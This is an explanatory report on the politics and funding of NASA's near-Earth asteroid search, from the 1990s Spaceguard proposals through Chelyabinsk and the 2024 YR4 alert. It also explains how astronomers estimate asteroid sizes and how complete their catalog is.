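*Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out in May and July 1998, the year the Spaceguard Survey began. The House had been asking for the survey since 1994, and Shoemaker had requested more money more than a year before either film. There was also a real scare that spring over 1997 XF11, an asteroid that astronomers expected to pass close to the Earth. The National Academies' *Exploration of Near Earth Objects* mentions the "recent excitement" about it. Any effect of the films is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the asteroid. There was little effect on funding in any case, because the search budget stayed between $3 million and $5 million for the next eleven years.

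The films may have done more to recruit supporters. Bruce Joel Rubin, who co-wrote *Deep Impact*, was one of the signers of the 2003 letter to Congress.

### Apophis and the law without money

Schmitt and colleagues sent their letter to Congress in July 2003, before astronomers had discovered Apophis. They asked for a search for asteroids smaller than 1 km, with the goal of predicting any close approach by an object more than 200 yards wide. They wanted to raise spending from about $3.5 million a year to at least $20 million.

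Astronomers found the asteroid Apophis in 2004. That December, the calculated chance that it would hit the Earth briefly reached 2.7%, before more data brought the figure down (Borzych, 2025, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*). Apophis is easily big enough to devastate a region. Just over a year later, on December 30, 2005, the president signed the George E. Brown Act.

The timing suggests that Apophis helped, but it doesn't show that Apophis was necessary, since prominent people were already asking for much the same thing. Whether the larger bill passed also mattered. The 1994 survey language failed along with the general space bill that contained it, while the George E. Brown Act was part of a NASA authorization bill that passed.

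The National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* found that the White House had not requested new funds to meet the goal and Congress had not appropriated any. Dreier counts five years after the Act in which the search received less than $4 million a year. More exactly, the first large request came a little over four years after the president signed the law, and the first large appropriation took effect almost six years after. That appropriation, for FY2012, was $20.4 million, about the amount requested in the 2003 letter.

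This delay is Dreier's best evidence that events produce laws and mandates but not money. Dreier (2023) wrote in *The Space Advocate* that "saving humanity wasn't enough" and that planetary defense also had to be useful in the short term.

The evidence is weaker than the slogan suggests, because it comes from a handful of events and one agency. A two-year window may also be too short to show an event's effect on the budget. In its 2008 spending law, Congress ordered the National Research Council study that NASA later cited when it asked for the first big increase. Apophis may therefore have affected the budget after all, through that law, the study and NASA's request. If so, it took seven years, and the money might still not have come without the plan to send astronauts to an asteroid.

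### Chelyabinsk and the doubling of FY2014

The asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk on February 15, 2013 was much smaller than any object NASA was required to look for. It released about as much energy as half a million tons of TNT, injured more than 1,500 people and damaged over 7,200 buildings, according to Borzych. Hundreds of people filmed it.

The White House then asked Congress to double the search budget to $40.5 million. The Space Review says it did so "in the wake of" Chelyabinsk and takes the increase as a sign of growing awareness. Dreier disagrees, since he thinks the White House had already settled the figure. The dates are these:

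- **2012:** The Keck Institute for Space Studies publishes a plan for capturing an asteroid and estimates the cost at $2.6 billion.
- **February 15, 2013:** The asteroid explodes over Chelyabinsk.
- **April 10, 2013:** The White House releases the FY2014 request, which includes a capture mission and the larger search budget.
- **January 2014:** Congress provides the full $40.5 million.

The request came out eight weeks after the explosion, so "in the wake of" is true, but the timing doesn't show that the explosion caused the increase. Eight weeks is very little time to add a new program to a budget. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's FY2014 Budget Request Includes Asteroid Retrieval Mission* also traces the capture mission to the Keck plan, which rules out Chelyabinsk as its origin. In written testimony to Congress, NASA listed better asteroid detection among the things the capture initiative would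 pay for.

Still, Dreier cites no internal document showing that the figure was final. The White House normally publishes its budget in early February but was two months late that year, so officials could in principle have changed the number after the explosion. A draft from before February 15 containing the $40.5 million would settle the question. Without one, Dreier's version is more likely but unproven.

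Chelyabinsk may have frightened legislators, but Congress still gave the asteroid search exactly what the White House requested, as it had in the two previous years. CIO, a technology magazine, had suggested at the time that the fireball might win the asteroid plan more support in Congress.

Any effect of Chelyabinsk is more likely to show in the FY2015 budget, which the White House wrote entirely after the explosion. The FY2014 increase was supposed to last only one year, but the White House asked for $40 million again. Chelyabinsk may have helped make the increase permanent. However, the Asteroid Redirect Mission could also explain the request, since it was still NASA's plan in FY2015 and needed the search just as much as before.

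NASA's other responses in 2013 mostly used what it already had. It restarted WISE, a space telescope it had switched off two years earlier, to look for NEOs. In June it announced a "Grand Challenge" that invited companies, universities and amateurs to suggest ways of finding and stopping asteroids. Later accounts also connect Chelyabinsk with the creation of the planetary defense office. Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg write in *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* that NASA's new responsibility in 2016 followed the explosion and reflected growing concern. SpacePolicyOnline separates the two influences much as Dreier does, crediting the astronaut mission with the money and Chelyabinsk with having "galvanized interest".

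### The two groups the UN endorsed

The clearest institutional change after Chelyabinsk was the creation of two international groups. The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space endorsed recommendations for them in 2013. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, links observatories and the centers that calculate orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which the European Space Agency (ESA) chairs, brings space agencies together to discuss how to deflect a threatening object.

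The Space Review says Chelyabinsk spurred this work. The meteor may have sped up the decision, but international committees rarely create two new bodies within a year, so much of the drafting probably predated the meteor. As with the comet, the event seems to have come when a plan was almost ready.

The groups act at fixed thresholds. IAWN issues a warning when an object more than 10 meters across has a better than 1% chance of hitting the Earth. SMPAG's guidelines say it should start planning missions if the object is also over 50 meters across and the possible impact is less than 50 years away. Governments agreed on these numbers in advance, so nobody has to decide during a scare how serious a threat must be to warrant action.

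### How far the program really lacked a disaster

The Chelyabinsk meteor makes the phrase "without a disaster" harder to defend. Nobody died, but it injured 1,500 people and damaged thousands of buildings, which most emergency planners would call a disaster. However, it happened in Russia, and it came too late to explain the program's first big increase, since the search budget had already reached $20 million a year by then.

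The comet is stronger evidence against the claim that no event drove the program. When the astronaut planners needed more asteroids in 2010, they could pay to expand a search that NASA had begun in 1998. The House had demanded that search in the week the comet hit Jupiter, and without the comet there might have been much less to expand. So an event can be important to a program's funding even if no money follows it for sixteen years. Anyone hoping to copy the program would be copying one that had alarming events, though no mass-casualty disaster.

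### 2024 YR4: the warning system's first real use

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. The first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032. Such figures usually drop to zero within days, but this one kept rising.

The estimated chance of an impact can rise while the asteroid stays on the same course, because better measurements narrow the range of places it could be. Suppose it could be anywhere along a line a million kilometers long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide and covers 1.3% of that line. If better measurements cut the line in half and the Earth is still on it, the chance of an impact doubles. Once the Earth falls outside the shortened line, the chance drops to almost nothing. In mid-January, Davide Farnocchia, who calculates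 orbits at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimated a 70% chance that the impact probability would pass 1%.

It did so on January 27. Two days later, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), the first such warning outside an exercise, gave the probability as 1.3%. The new US administration was nine days old, and NASA had to work out whom to notify in other agencies and explain the procedure to officials who had never heard of it.

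The asteroid also met SMPAG's criteria for mission planning, but on February 5 the group sensibly decided to wait for the observations still to come that spring. The probability peaked at 3.1% on February 18, above Apophis's peak, and was below 1% by February 21. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004% on February 24.

Lance Benner, who leads asteroid radar research at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told Borzych that the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico would probably have ruled out an impact early on. But Arecibo collapsed in 2020, and the other available radar could have reached the asteroid only until about December 29, when no one yet knew it was unusual.

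The Moon was still at risk. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gave a 1.7% chance of a lunar impact in 2032. That spring the asteroid became too faint for telescopes on the ground, and it will stay too faint until 2028. The James Webb Space Telescope could still see it in May, and the new measurements raised the chance to about 4%. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, found it again in February 2026 with the same telescope. They calculate that it will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's center, give or take 800 km, and they rule out an Earth impact for the next hundred years. (Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* gives 21,200 km, which appears to be the distance from the Moon's surface.)

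The alarm made some influential people more sympathetic to the program. Four days before the probability peaked, Jared Isaacman, the White House's choice to run NASA, wrote that planetary defense seemed "disproportionately underfunded". The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* reports that Representative George Whitesides asked at a House hearing in May 2025 whether NASA should spend more on planetary defense.

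The scare had no clear effect on the budget. Congress gave NEO Surveyor about $34 million more than the White House requested for FY2026, but it was rejecting cuts across NASA science at the time, and the telescope was already in its most expensive years. The scare also didn't lead to funding for anything new in the months after it. At the same hearing, NASA's science chief, Nicola Fox, said the agency had looked for a way to send another mission to Apophis before its 2029 flyby but found none it could afford.

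## Who argued for the program: scientists, advocates and the public

A small group of astronomers and geologists had spent more than a decade arguing that asteroids were dangerous, so the House had a survey plan to vote for when the comet hit Jupiter in 1994. Few of these scientists had much money for this work, and many of their colleagues thought the subject was silly or a threat to their own research. The planetary scientist Clark Chapman describes those years in detail in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998). He took part in many of the events, so his account is well informed but not neutral.

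### From the dinosaurs to Snowmass

The Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote about the danger of asteroid impacts in 1941, and in the late 1960s a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how to stop an asteroid on a collision course with Earth. Neither led to a government program.

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues reported that a thin layer of clay at Gubbio, Italy, contained an unusually large amount of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and much more common in asteroids. The layer dated from the time the dinosaurs died out, about 66 million years ago, so the group proposed that an asteroid about six miles wide had hit the Earth and caused the extinction. Most scientists outside paleontology came to accept the idea during the 1980s. In 1991 geologists identified the crater under the Yucatán in Mexico.

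Asteroid defense began separately from this discovery. In June 1980, the month the Alvarez paper came out, NASA's outside advisers met on Martha's Vineyard to look for new directions for the agency, and one panel suggested studying the danger from asteroids and comets. Chapman found no evidence that the Alvarez work prompted this suggestion. By then, Tom Gehrels of the University of Arizona was already promoting Spacewatch, a telescope to look for asteroids near the Earth. The dinosaur hypothesis helped more in later years, by getting scientists in other fields used to the idea that impacts affect life on Earth.

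NASA followed up with a workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981. Its chairman was Eugene Shoemaker, the geologist who had shown that Meteor Crater in Arizona came from an impact. The participants concluded that an impact much smaller than the one that killed the dinosaurs could threaten civilization, and that there was a small but real chance of one. They also discussed how to find a threatening object and destroy it with nuclear explosives.

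They wrote a 90-page draft report, which NASA never published. Some people suspected that the agency was nervous about the nuclear material. Chapman later interviewed Shoemaker and the NASA official responsible, and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work to finish it. The findings reached the public in 1989, when Chapman and David Morrison described them in the last chapter of a popular book, *Cosmic Catastrophes*.

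### The giggle factor

Even other scientists were reluctant to listen. Chapman and Morrison submitted a paper on the present-day hazard to a 1988 conference on mass extinctions, and the organizers rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion of the distant past. After an appeal, the organizers allowed them a poster but no talk. The journal *Science* rejected a later article without review, but *Nature* published it in early 1994.

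Outside science, supporters of asteroid defense faced ridicule, which Chapman calls the "giggle factor". Columnists made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle after he expressed concern about asteroids in a speech to aerospace engineers. Others suspected that scientists were after money. An editorial in Times Higher Education called a detailed search "a useful wheeze for getting more cash into solar system studies". That suspicion was reasonable, since some of the people asking for telescopes would be using them themselves.

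The scientists responded by comparing asteroids with familiar dangers. In 1994, Sagan and Ostro estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 km wide would probably kill more than a billion people. If that happened once in a million years, the average would be 1,000 deaths a year, although almost every year would have none. Chapman put the average in the hundreds, similar to the annual death toll from some natural hazards that governments already prepare for.

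This calculation made asteroids a respectable subject for a government study, but it was a poor way to get money. The physicist Edward Teller, often called the father of the hydrogen bomb, told a meeting in 1995 that multiplying a huge disaster by a tiny probability satisfies mathematicians, but that politicians pay most attention to what may happen before they leave office. The calculation also did not put asteroids ahead of other dangers. Chapman himself thought many hazards, mostly medical, accidental or related to war, deserved more urgent attention.

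When Congress asked for a search plan in 1990, NASA put Morrison in charge of it. He and an international committee proposed six telescopes with 2.5-meter mirrors that would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run for 25 years. They took the name Spaceguard from a 1973 novel by Arthur C. Clarke. NASA printed few copies of the report and issued no press release.

### The quarrel with the weapons laboratories

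Congress had also asked how to stop an asteroid. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception workshop* records the meeting that NASA sponsored on this question in January 1992, three weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, and some of the most prominent participants had promoted the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", the US program to shoot down Soviet missiles.

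The astronomers and weapons scientists disagreed about which asteroids mattered. Lowell Wood, a weapons scientist and protégé of Teller, had calculated that objects at least 4 meters across struck about once a year and killed hundreds of people a year on average. Morrison (2003) recalls that this perplexed the astronomers because it so plainly contradicted reality. He and Shoemaker told the meeting that such small objects do not get through the atmosphere. Nobody asked them a question, and most of the weapons scientists then presented last-moment ways to shoot down 4-meter asteroids, which some astronomers noticed were about the size of a long-range missile.

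The size of asteroid the government wanted to defend against determined what it would need to buy. Astronomers usually see small asteroids too late for any defense except an interceptor waiting on a launch pad. They can find a kilometer-wide asteroid decades before it hits, so the government can start with telescopes and build a weapon only if astronomers find an asteroid on course to hit Earth.

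The organizers had kept reporters out of the workshop, which made the press more suspicious. *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Chapman asked the organizers to leave his name off their report. He thinks the controversy was one reason NASA wanted little to do with the subject afterward. In 1992 the agency reportedly had $1.5 million available to improve searches, but less than $500,000 was left when it allocated the money in 1993.

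Teller came closer to the astronomers' position within a year. By the spring of 1992 he accepted that small asteroids were not the problem, and by January 1993 he accepted a ground-based survey. He still wanted to test nuclear explosives on passing asteroids. At a meeting in Erice, Sicily, in 1993, almost everyone else opposed this, including Pete Worden, the Air Force colonel who had organized the meeting. The participants finally agreed on a statement that "many of us" believed tests could wait until a specific threat appeared, though according to Morrison, the "many" were nearly everyone except Teller. The statement, printed in *The Collision of an Asteroid or Comet with the Earth*, also supported telescopes like those in the Spaceguard plan.

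Carl Sagan, the best-known astronomer in the United States, objected to deflection altogether because someone might use the same technology to push an asteroid toward the Earth. He also wondered whether scientists should look for asteroids at all, because the military might react dangerously to a discovery.

Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication, argues in *Colliding Worlds* (2007) that the astronomers helped the weapons designers more than they realized. She says the astronomers presented the danger through stories in which technology saves the world. Because such stories require a weapon at the end, in her view these stories drew the astronomers toward military solutions and made weapons in space seem more legitimate.

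The links to the military were close. Scientific American's *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?* traces the term "planetary defense" to an Air Force study of how the United States could keep the "high ground" in space. Some politicians also made the connection Mellor worries about. Spiked's *Rocking our world?* (2002) reports that Representative Dana Rohrabacher proposed tying missile defense to asteroid defense.

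Chapman and Morrison, by contrast, both describe astronomers openly opposing nuclear tests. They wrote before Mellor's article appeared and have an interest in that version of events, but the Erice statement supports them. So does the later spending, since the United States bought telescopes and never built a standing asteroid interceptor. This shows that the astronomers won the dispute over what to buy first, but it doesn't refute Mellor, whose argument concerns how people came to think about space weapons. The nuclear question returned in 2007, when NASA favored nuclear explosives in a report to Congress on deflection, according to Scientific American.

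By 1995 the former opponents were working together on Shoemaker's second committee, which included scientists from Los Alamos and Air Force Space Command. NASA's *Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report* proposed two main telescopes with mirrors of about 2 meters, instead of the six telescopes in Morrison's plan, because Air Force-sponsored research had produced much better electronic detectors. NASA would pay $24 million over five years. The committee expected the survey to find 60–70% of kilometer-sized objects within a decade, compared with about 25% if NASA kept spending its usual $1 million a year.

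Shoemaker was overcommitted again, and the report came out nearly a year late. By then, public interest in the comet had faded and control of Congress had changed. NASA forwarded the report but recommended against starting the survey, citing its budget. So few people were doing this work that one man's schedule may have made the survey miss its best political opportunity.

### The champions

George Brown, a California Democrat who chaired the House science committee in the early 1990s, was the first important supporter in Congress. Terry Dawson, a committee staff member, did much of the work. He was one of about 25 congressional staff members who met Morrison in June 1989, and the next year, at Brown's direction, he wrote the request for the two NASA studies. Chapman credits Dawson with keeping the subject before Congress until the Republicans took the House in 1995 and he left. Congress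 then held no hearing on Shoemaker's report. Chapman saw no notable difference between the parties on asteroids, so the change of majority seems to have hurt the effort mainly because the committee lost the person who knew the subject.

Rohrabacher, a California Republican, took up the cause as chairman of the House space subcommittee. In May 1998 he held a hearing at which he, Brown and other members of both parties criticized NASA for neglecting the hazard. Brown died the following year. Rohrabacher later introduced the survey bill named for Brown, which became law in 2005.

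Having a champion in each party helped the cause survive a change of majority. But both men worked on the science committee, which does not write appropriations. This may be partly why Congress told NASA to search for asteroids many years before it funded the search.

Lindley Johnson was the program's longest-serving champion inside NASA. As an Air Force officer, he helped write the part of the study that introduced the term "planetary defense". He retired from active duty in 2003, joined NASA and ran the asteroid program for about two decades. He was the only program executive auditors found in 2014, and in 2016 he became the first head of the planetary defense office. His long tenure gave outside supporters a reliable ally at headquarters, but it also left the program heavily dependent on him, as it had earlier depended on Shoemaker.

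The Planetary Society, which Sagan helped found in 1980, supported the search with money and lobbying. By 1998 it had funded the work of Eleanor Helin and other asteroid hunters for more than a decade. In 1997 it began the Shoemaker Grants, which still help observers around the world find and track asteroids. According to the society's *When to worry about an asteroid impact*, members wrote to Congress in support of NEO Surveyor between 2020 and 2024, and the work "paid off when Congress finally funded the mission in 2024".

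Congress was already paying for the telescope before NASA approved its construction in November 2022, so that claim is too simple. The society has a better case for FY2023, when the $130 million cut was proposed. The NASA Office of Inspector General reports that NASA had expected to need $174.2 million for the mission that year and received $90 million. The full cut would have left about $44 million. The letters may have helped restore some of the money, but they did not prevent a delay.

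### Why planetary scientists gave so little support

A month after the Chelyabinsk explosion, NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, testified to the House about the threat of a catastrophic impact. *Heaven Can't Wait* (Marks, 2015) quotes him as saying, "This is not an issue that we should worry about in the near term." Many planetary scientists had also long seen the asteroid search as a competitor.

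Much of this was about money. In the late 1990s NASA spent $1.4 million to $1.8 million on asteroid searches, and most of it came from a grant program of about $10 million a year that paid astronomers to study planets, moons and comets. This left less money for those astronomers, and many thought the search did not belong in a budget for basic research. Wesley Huntress, who ran NASA's space science in the mid-1990s, also saw it as competition for the research he favored.

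NASA classifies planetary defense as applied science, which has a practical purpose. Most of its planetary missions are exploratory science, meant to answer questions about how planets formed or whether they could support life. The NASA Office of Inspector General concluded in 2025 that this difference had put planetary defense at a disadvantage when NASA chose missions, funded programs and supported research. An advisory group of asteroid and comet scientists said that NEO Surveyor had trouble getting selected because scientists did not see planetary defense as valuable. Some white papers include complaints of an institutional bias.

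These complaints come largely from people who work on asteroids and would benefit from more money, but the planetary defense office's position within NASA supports the complaints. In FY2023 the office had about 8% of the planetary science division's funding, and it was the only one of the division's four offices that produced applied science. That September it proposed a higher rank for its head. A division official told the auditors that the job deserved the higher rank, but that other positions had to come first.

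The history of NEOCam, the infrared telescope that became NEO Surveyor, shows the problem most clearly. Its team entered NASA's Discovery competition in 2006, 2010 and 2015. It lost first to GRAIL, which mapped the Moon's gravity, then to InSight, which studied the interior of Mars, and finally, in January 2017, to Lucy and Psyche, both designed to visit asteroids. The reviewers were open to asteroid missions, but Lucy and Psyche would study distant asteroids to learn about the early solar system, while NEOCam would mostly count the ones that might hit Earth.

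NEOCam's three losses in NASA's Discovery competition show that a scientific competition was the wrong way to choose a safety project. A telescope could be the best way to meet a legal mandate and still come second or third every time. NASA dealt with this in 2019 by taking the telescope out of the competition and developing it directly. The losses do not prove bias, because most Discovery proposals lose. NASA received more than two dozen in the 2015 round, and NEOCam was one of five finalists. NASA also gave the team money to develop its detectors after the second bid and to continue its studies after the third.

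Planetary scientists as a group first backed planetary defense in 2022, when the National Academies included it in their ten-year plan, the decadal survey. Seven months later, NASA committed to building NEO Surveyor. In 2023 the White House issued a new national strategy, partly because scientists had begun to give planetary defense a higher priority, and NASA published its own strategy for the first time.

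But NASA had decided to develop the telescope three years before the decadal survey appeared, so the endorsement could at most have protected the telescope. The survey's advice on future missions has had less effect. It recommended a mission to practice flying past a threatening asteroid at short notice, but NASA's 2025 projections included no money for one. The auditors described a stalemate in which managers wanted a detailed long-term plan before they promised funding, while the office could not write a realistic plan without knowing how much funding to expect. The office also had few people to write one, since all its part-time help added up to about three full-time employees.

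### What the polls measure

The public knew little about asteroids when the campaign began. In early 1993 Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, found that only 25% of Americans had heard of the impact hazard. The people he polled generally respected what scientists told them about the hazard, but were wary of plans to do anything about it, especially military plans.

Thirty years later, the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,329 American adults between May 30 and June 4, 2023, and asked how high a priority NASA should give to each item on a list of things it does or could do. Monitoring asteroids and other objects that could hit the Earth came first, with 60% calling it a top priority. Monitoring the climate got 50%, sending astronauts to the Moon 12%, and sending them to Mars 11%.

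NASA spends more on returning astronauts to the Moon, billions of dollars a year, than it does on asteroids, even though more people in the poll called asteroids a top priority. But respondents could call everything a top priority, and Pew did not ask what they would give up or whether the issue would affect their vote, so it was easy to approve of an asteroid search.

Public opinion also barely changed while the program's budget grew. In 2018 Pew asked 2,541 adults a similar question, and 62% called asteroid monitoring a top priority. Over the next five years the budget rose from $76 million to $137.8 million and NASA hit an asteroid with a spacecraft, yet the figure was 60% in 2023. The 2023 survey came too early to measure any effect of the 2024 YR4 alarm. The NASA Office of Inspector General lists public support among the things that were not enough for NASA to meet its 2020 search deadline.

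This kind of support probably does more to prevent cuts than to win increases. A legislator who votes for asteroid funding takes almost no political risk, and no organized group wants the search to fail. But hardly any voters will punish a legislator who forgets about the search, so someone other than the voters has to get its funding into the budget.

### Sentinel, the telescope that donors were to pay for

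In 2012 a group of advocates, the B612 Foundation, tried to do without the government. *Testimony of Russell Schweickart, Hearing on Near-Earth Objects* (Schweickart, 2007) describes the foundation as a private nonprofit that astronauts, astronomers, planetary scientists and engineers set up in 2002 to develop ways of diverting asteroids. Schweickart, an Apollo 9 astronaut, was its chairman, and Chapman was another founder.

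B612 shifted its focus from diverting asteroids to finding them. In June 2012 it announced Sentinel, an infrared space telescope that would orbit the Sun at about the distance of Venus. Facing away from the Sun, it could see asteroids that the Sun's glare hides from telescopes on Earth. The foundation expected to raise about $450 million from donors, and its leaders pointed out that private donors had paid similar amounts for museums and concert halls. NASA agreed to provide communications and technical advice but not funding.

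The sum equaled 22 years of NASA spending on its whole asteroid search at the FY2012 rate. B612 raised a small fraction of it. NASA ended the agreement in 2015 after the foundation missed its deadlines. B612 later gave up the telescope and turned to software that finds asteroids in existing images.

Donations are much harder to raise for asteroid detection than for a concert hall. A donor to a concert hall gets a building to visit, often with the donor's name on it, while a telescope that warns of impacts protects donors and non-donors equally. B612 also could not offer donors a partial success, because half the money would not have bought a working spacecraft.

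Donations had worked well at a smaller scale. In 1998 NASA paid only a quarter of the cost of Spacewatch, an asteroid search in Arizona, and private donors paid most of the rest. Gene and Carolyn Shoemaker reported that they had no NASA funding in the year they and David Levy discovered the comet that hit Jupiter. Private donors and volunteers kept parts of the search going for years before NASA funded them adequately. But they could not replace the agency once the job required a spacecraft such as NASA's infrared telescope, which is now expected to cost $1.6 billion.

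## A target that can be counted: finding 90% of the asteroids

An asteroid catalog is useful even when it is half complete, whereas B612's telescope would have been useless half-built, so NASA can report partial progress to Congress every year. To measure that progress, astronomers keep a record of the asteroids they have found and compare it with the total number, which they can only estimate.

### From a moving point to an orbit

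A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in a night. The stars stay in place from one picture to the next, while an asteroid shifts slightly. Software looks for points that move steadily in one direction, and astronomers check the doubtful ones. An asteroid close to Earth may move so fast that it leaves a streak, which standard software handles less well.

The observers send the time, position and brightness of each moving point to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects measurements from all over the world. If the point doesn't match a known asteroid, the center posts it online so others can look for it over the next few nights. These follow-up observers range from professionals with huge telescopes to amateurs in their backyards (Reddy 2019, *The State of Planetary Defense*).

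Follow-up observations are essential because a few hours of measurements fit many different orbits. Measurements over the following days and weeks rule out most of those orbits. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses the measurements to calculate a precise orbit and, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the chance of an impact over the next century. For nearly every asteroid, that chance soon falls to almost zero.

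In October 2008 the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona became the first to find an asteroid before it hit the Earth. The object, 2008 TC3, was a few meters across, too small to do much harm. Professionals and amateurs tracked it for 19 hours before it broke up over northern Sudan, where searchers later collected 3.9 kg of meteorites, according to the National Academies.

### Judging size from brightness

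Congress and NASA set their targets in meters, but an asteroid usually looks like a point of light even through a large telescope. Astronomers estimate its diameter, D, from its brightness:

D = (1329 km / √p) × 10^(−H/5)

H is the absolute magnitude, which is how bright the asteroid would look if it were fully lit and one Earth-Sun distance from both the Sun and the observer. Fainter asteroids have a higher H, and a difference of five means a factor of 100 in brightness. The reflectivity, p, is roughly the share of sunlight the surface reflects.

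An asteroid with H = 22 and p = 0.14 is about 140 meters across. The square root of 0.14 is about 0.374, and 1329 km divided by that is about 3,550 km. Multiplying this by the other term, 10^(−4.4) or about 0.00004, gives about 0.14 km.

Astronomers can measure H for nearly every asteroid they find, but they seldom know p, so they assume an average of about 0.14. Our asteroid would be about 237 meters wide if it reflects 5% of the light, but only about 106 meters wide if it reflects 25%. The darker version would have eleven times the volume of the more reflective one, though both would look equally bright. Most counts of asteroids "at least 140 meters across" are therefore counts of asteroids with H of 22 or less.

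An infrared telescope avoids much of this problem. A dark asteroid absorbs more sunlight and gives off more heat, so heat is a better guide to size than reflected light. Reddy reports that astronomers combined infrared measurements from the WISE telescope with ordinary images to work out the diameters of nearly 200,000 asteroids and comets, though only several hundred were near-Earth objects.

The conversion from brightness to size also affects how many asteroids count as kilometer-sized. Morrison's 1992 report treated H = 18 as equivalent to 1 km. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) used 17.75 instead, because newer measurements showed that asteroids reflected more light than astronomers had thought. By the study's figures, about 1,230 near-Earth asteroids are brighter than H = 18 and about 940 are brighter than 17.75, so the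 change removed nearly a quarter of the kilometer-sized population. Some of the asteroids removed had already been found, so the percentage found changed less than the total did.

### Estimating how many are missing

Survey completeness is the number of objects above a given size that astronomers have found, divided by the estimated total. One way to estimate it is to check how often a survey comes across asteroids already in the catalog.

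As an invented example, suppose the catalog holds 850 asteroids larger than 1 km. Over the next few months a telescope detects 200 asteroids of that size, and 186 of them are already in the catalog. The catalog is then probably about 93% complete. The total population would be 850 divided by 0.93, or about 914, which leaves about 64 to find. With a sample of only 200, chance alone could easily move the result by three points either way, so this survey would not be enough to tell whether the search had passed 90%.

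The method also assumes that every asteroid is equally easy to see. Some are harder to see because their orbits keep them near the Sun in the sky or rarely bring them close to Earth. Earlier surveys probably missed these, and a new survey with a similar telescope will probably miss them too.

Suppose there are 1,000 asteroids, of which 900 are easy to see and 100 are hard. The catalog contains 837 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones, so it is about 85% complete. If a new survey detects only easy asteroids, about 93% of those it detects will already be in the catalog, and NASA would declare the 90% target met too early.

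Astronomers correct for this bias by simulating the survey on an imaginary population of asteroids. They add moonlight, bad weather and the limits of the telescope, and see what share the survey would have found. The accuracy of the correction depends on how realistic the assumed orbits are. The National Academies committee warned that the models become much less reliable once a search passes 90%, because the asteroids still missing tend to have unusual orbits.

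Completeness can also rise because astronomers lower their estimate of the total. Until about 2000, they commonly assumed there were 2,000 near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km, and the estimate then fell by about half. If they had found 500, the lower estimate alone would have raised completeness from 25% to about 50%.

### Progress toward the two targets

NASA narrowly missed its first target, which was to find 90% of the large objects by the end of 2008. In 2003 it said that astronomers had found about 60% of them, according to Universe Today. In January 2010 the National Academies committee put the figure at nearly 85% of about 940. NASA announced in September 2011 that it had passed 90%, after WISE data led to a new estimate of 981 objects, of which astronomers had found 911. None of the known objects has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next century.

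The 140-meter target is much harder because there are about 25,000 objects that large, and most are too faint to see unless they pass close to the Earth. Reddy reports that astronomers had found about a third of them by September 2019, and they missed the 2020 deadline. By April 2025 they had found about 45%, half of what the law requires. At roughly two percentage points a year, the search would not reach 90% until the mid-2040s.

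Two new telescopes should speed up the search. NASA expects NEO Surveyor to meet the 90% target within 10 to 12 years of operation, or around 2040 if it launches in 2028. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will help sooner. Its 8-meter telescope can photograph the whole visible sky several times a month and detect very faint objects. In June 2025 its scientists announced that about ten hours of early observations had revealed 2,104 new asteroids. Only seven were near-Earth objects, too few to estimate how quickly Rubin will add to the count of those at least 140 meters wide.

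The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy funded Rubin, largely for research on the distant universe. NASA therefore gets many asteroid discoveries without paying for the telescope. But it will still need other telescopes to follow them up, and some of these are in poor repair. One observatory told the NASA Office of Inspector General that two of its cameras were old and needed replacing.

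### How a catalog removes risk

Finding an asteroid can lower the estimated risk of an impact, though it doesn't change the asteroid's course. The National Academies compares a survey to looking both ways before crossing the street, which doesn't affect the traffic but lets you see whether it is safe to go. Until an asteroid is discovered, we have to allow for the chance that it will hit us. Once astronomers know its orbit and see that it will miss, they can remove it from the risk calculation, which they call "retiring" the risk.

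NASA's 2003 study is the main source for the size of that risk. NASA asked twelve scientists, led by Grant Stokes of the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whether it should look for asteroids smaller than 1 km. Stokes's team included Pete Worden, who had organized the Erice meeting ten years earlier. For each size of asteroid, the team calculated the average number of deaths a year, the measure astronomers had used in the 1990s to compare asteroids with familiar dangers.

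For example, the team estimated that an asteroid about 1.6 km across hits once in 3.3 million years and assumed that it would kill 10% of the world's population, or 600 million people at the time. That averages out to about 184 deaths a year. The team expected that the surveys would still have missed about a quarter of these asteroids by 2008, which would leave about 45 deaths a year. Adding up all the sizes gives these totals:

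| Expected deaths a year | Before any search | After the 1 km survey |
|---|---|---|
| Blasts on or over land | 61 | 51 |
| Tsunamis | 182 | 156 |
| Worldwide effects | 1,011 | 88 |
| Total | About 1,250 | About 300 |

The 1 km survey removed most of the risk because a few hundred large asteroids accounted for so much of it. Finding 90% of the objects over 140 meters would reduce the total to fewer than 30.

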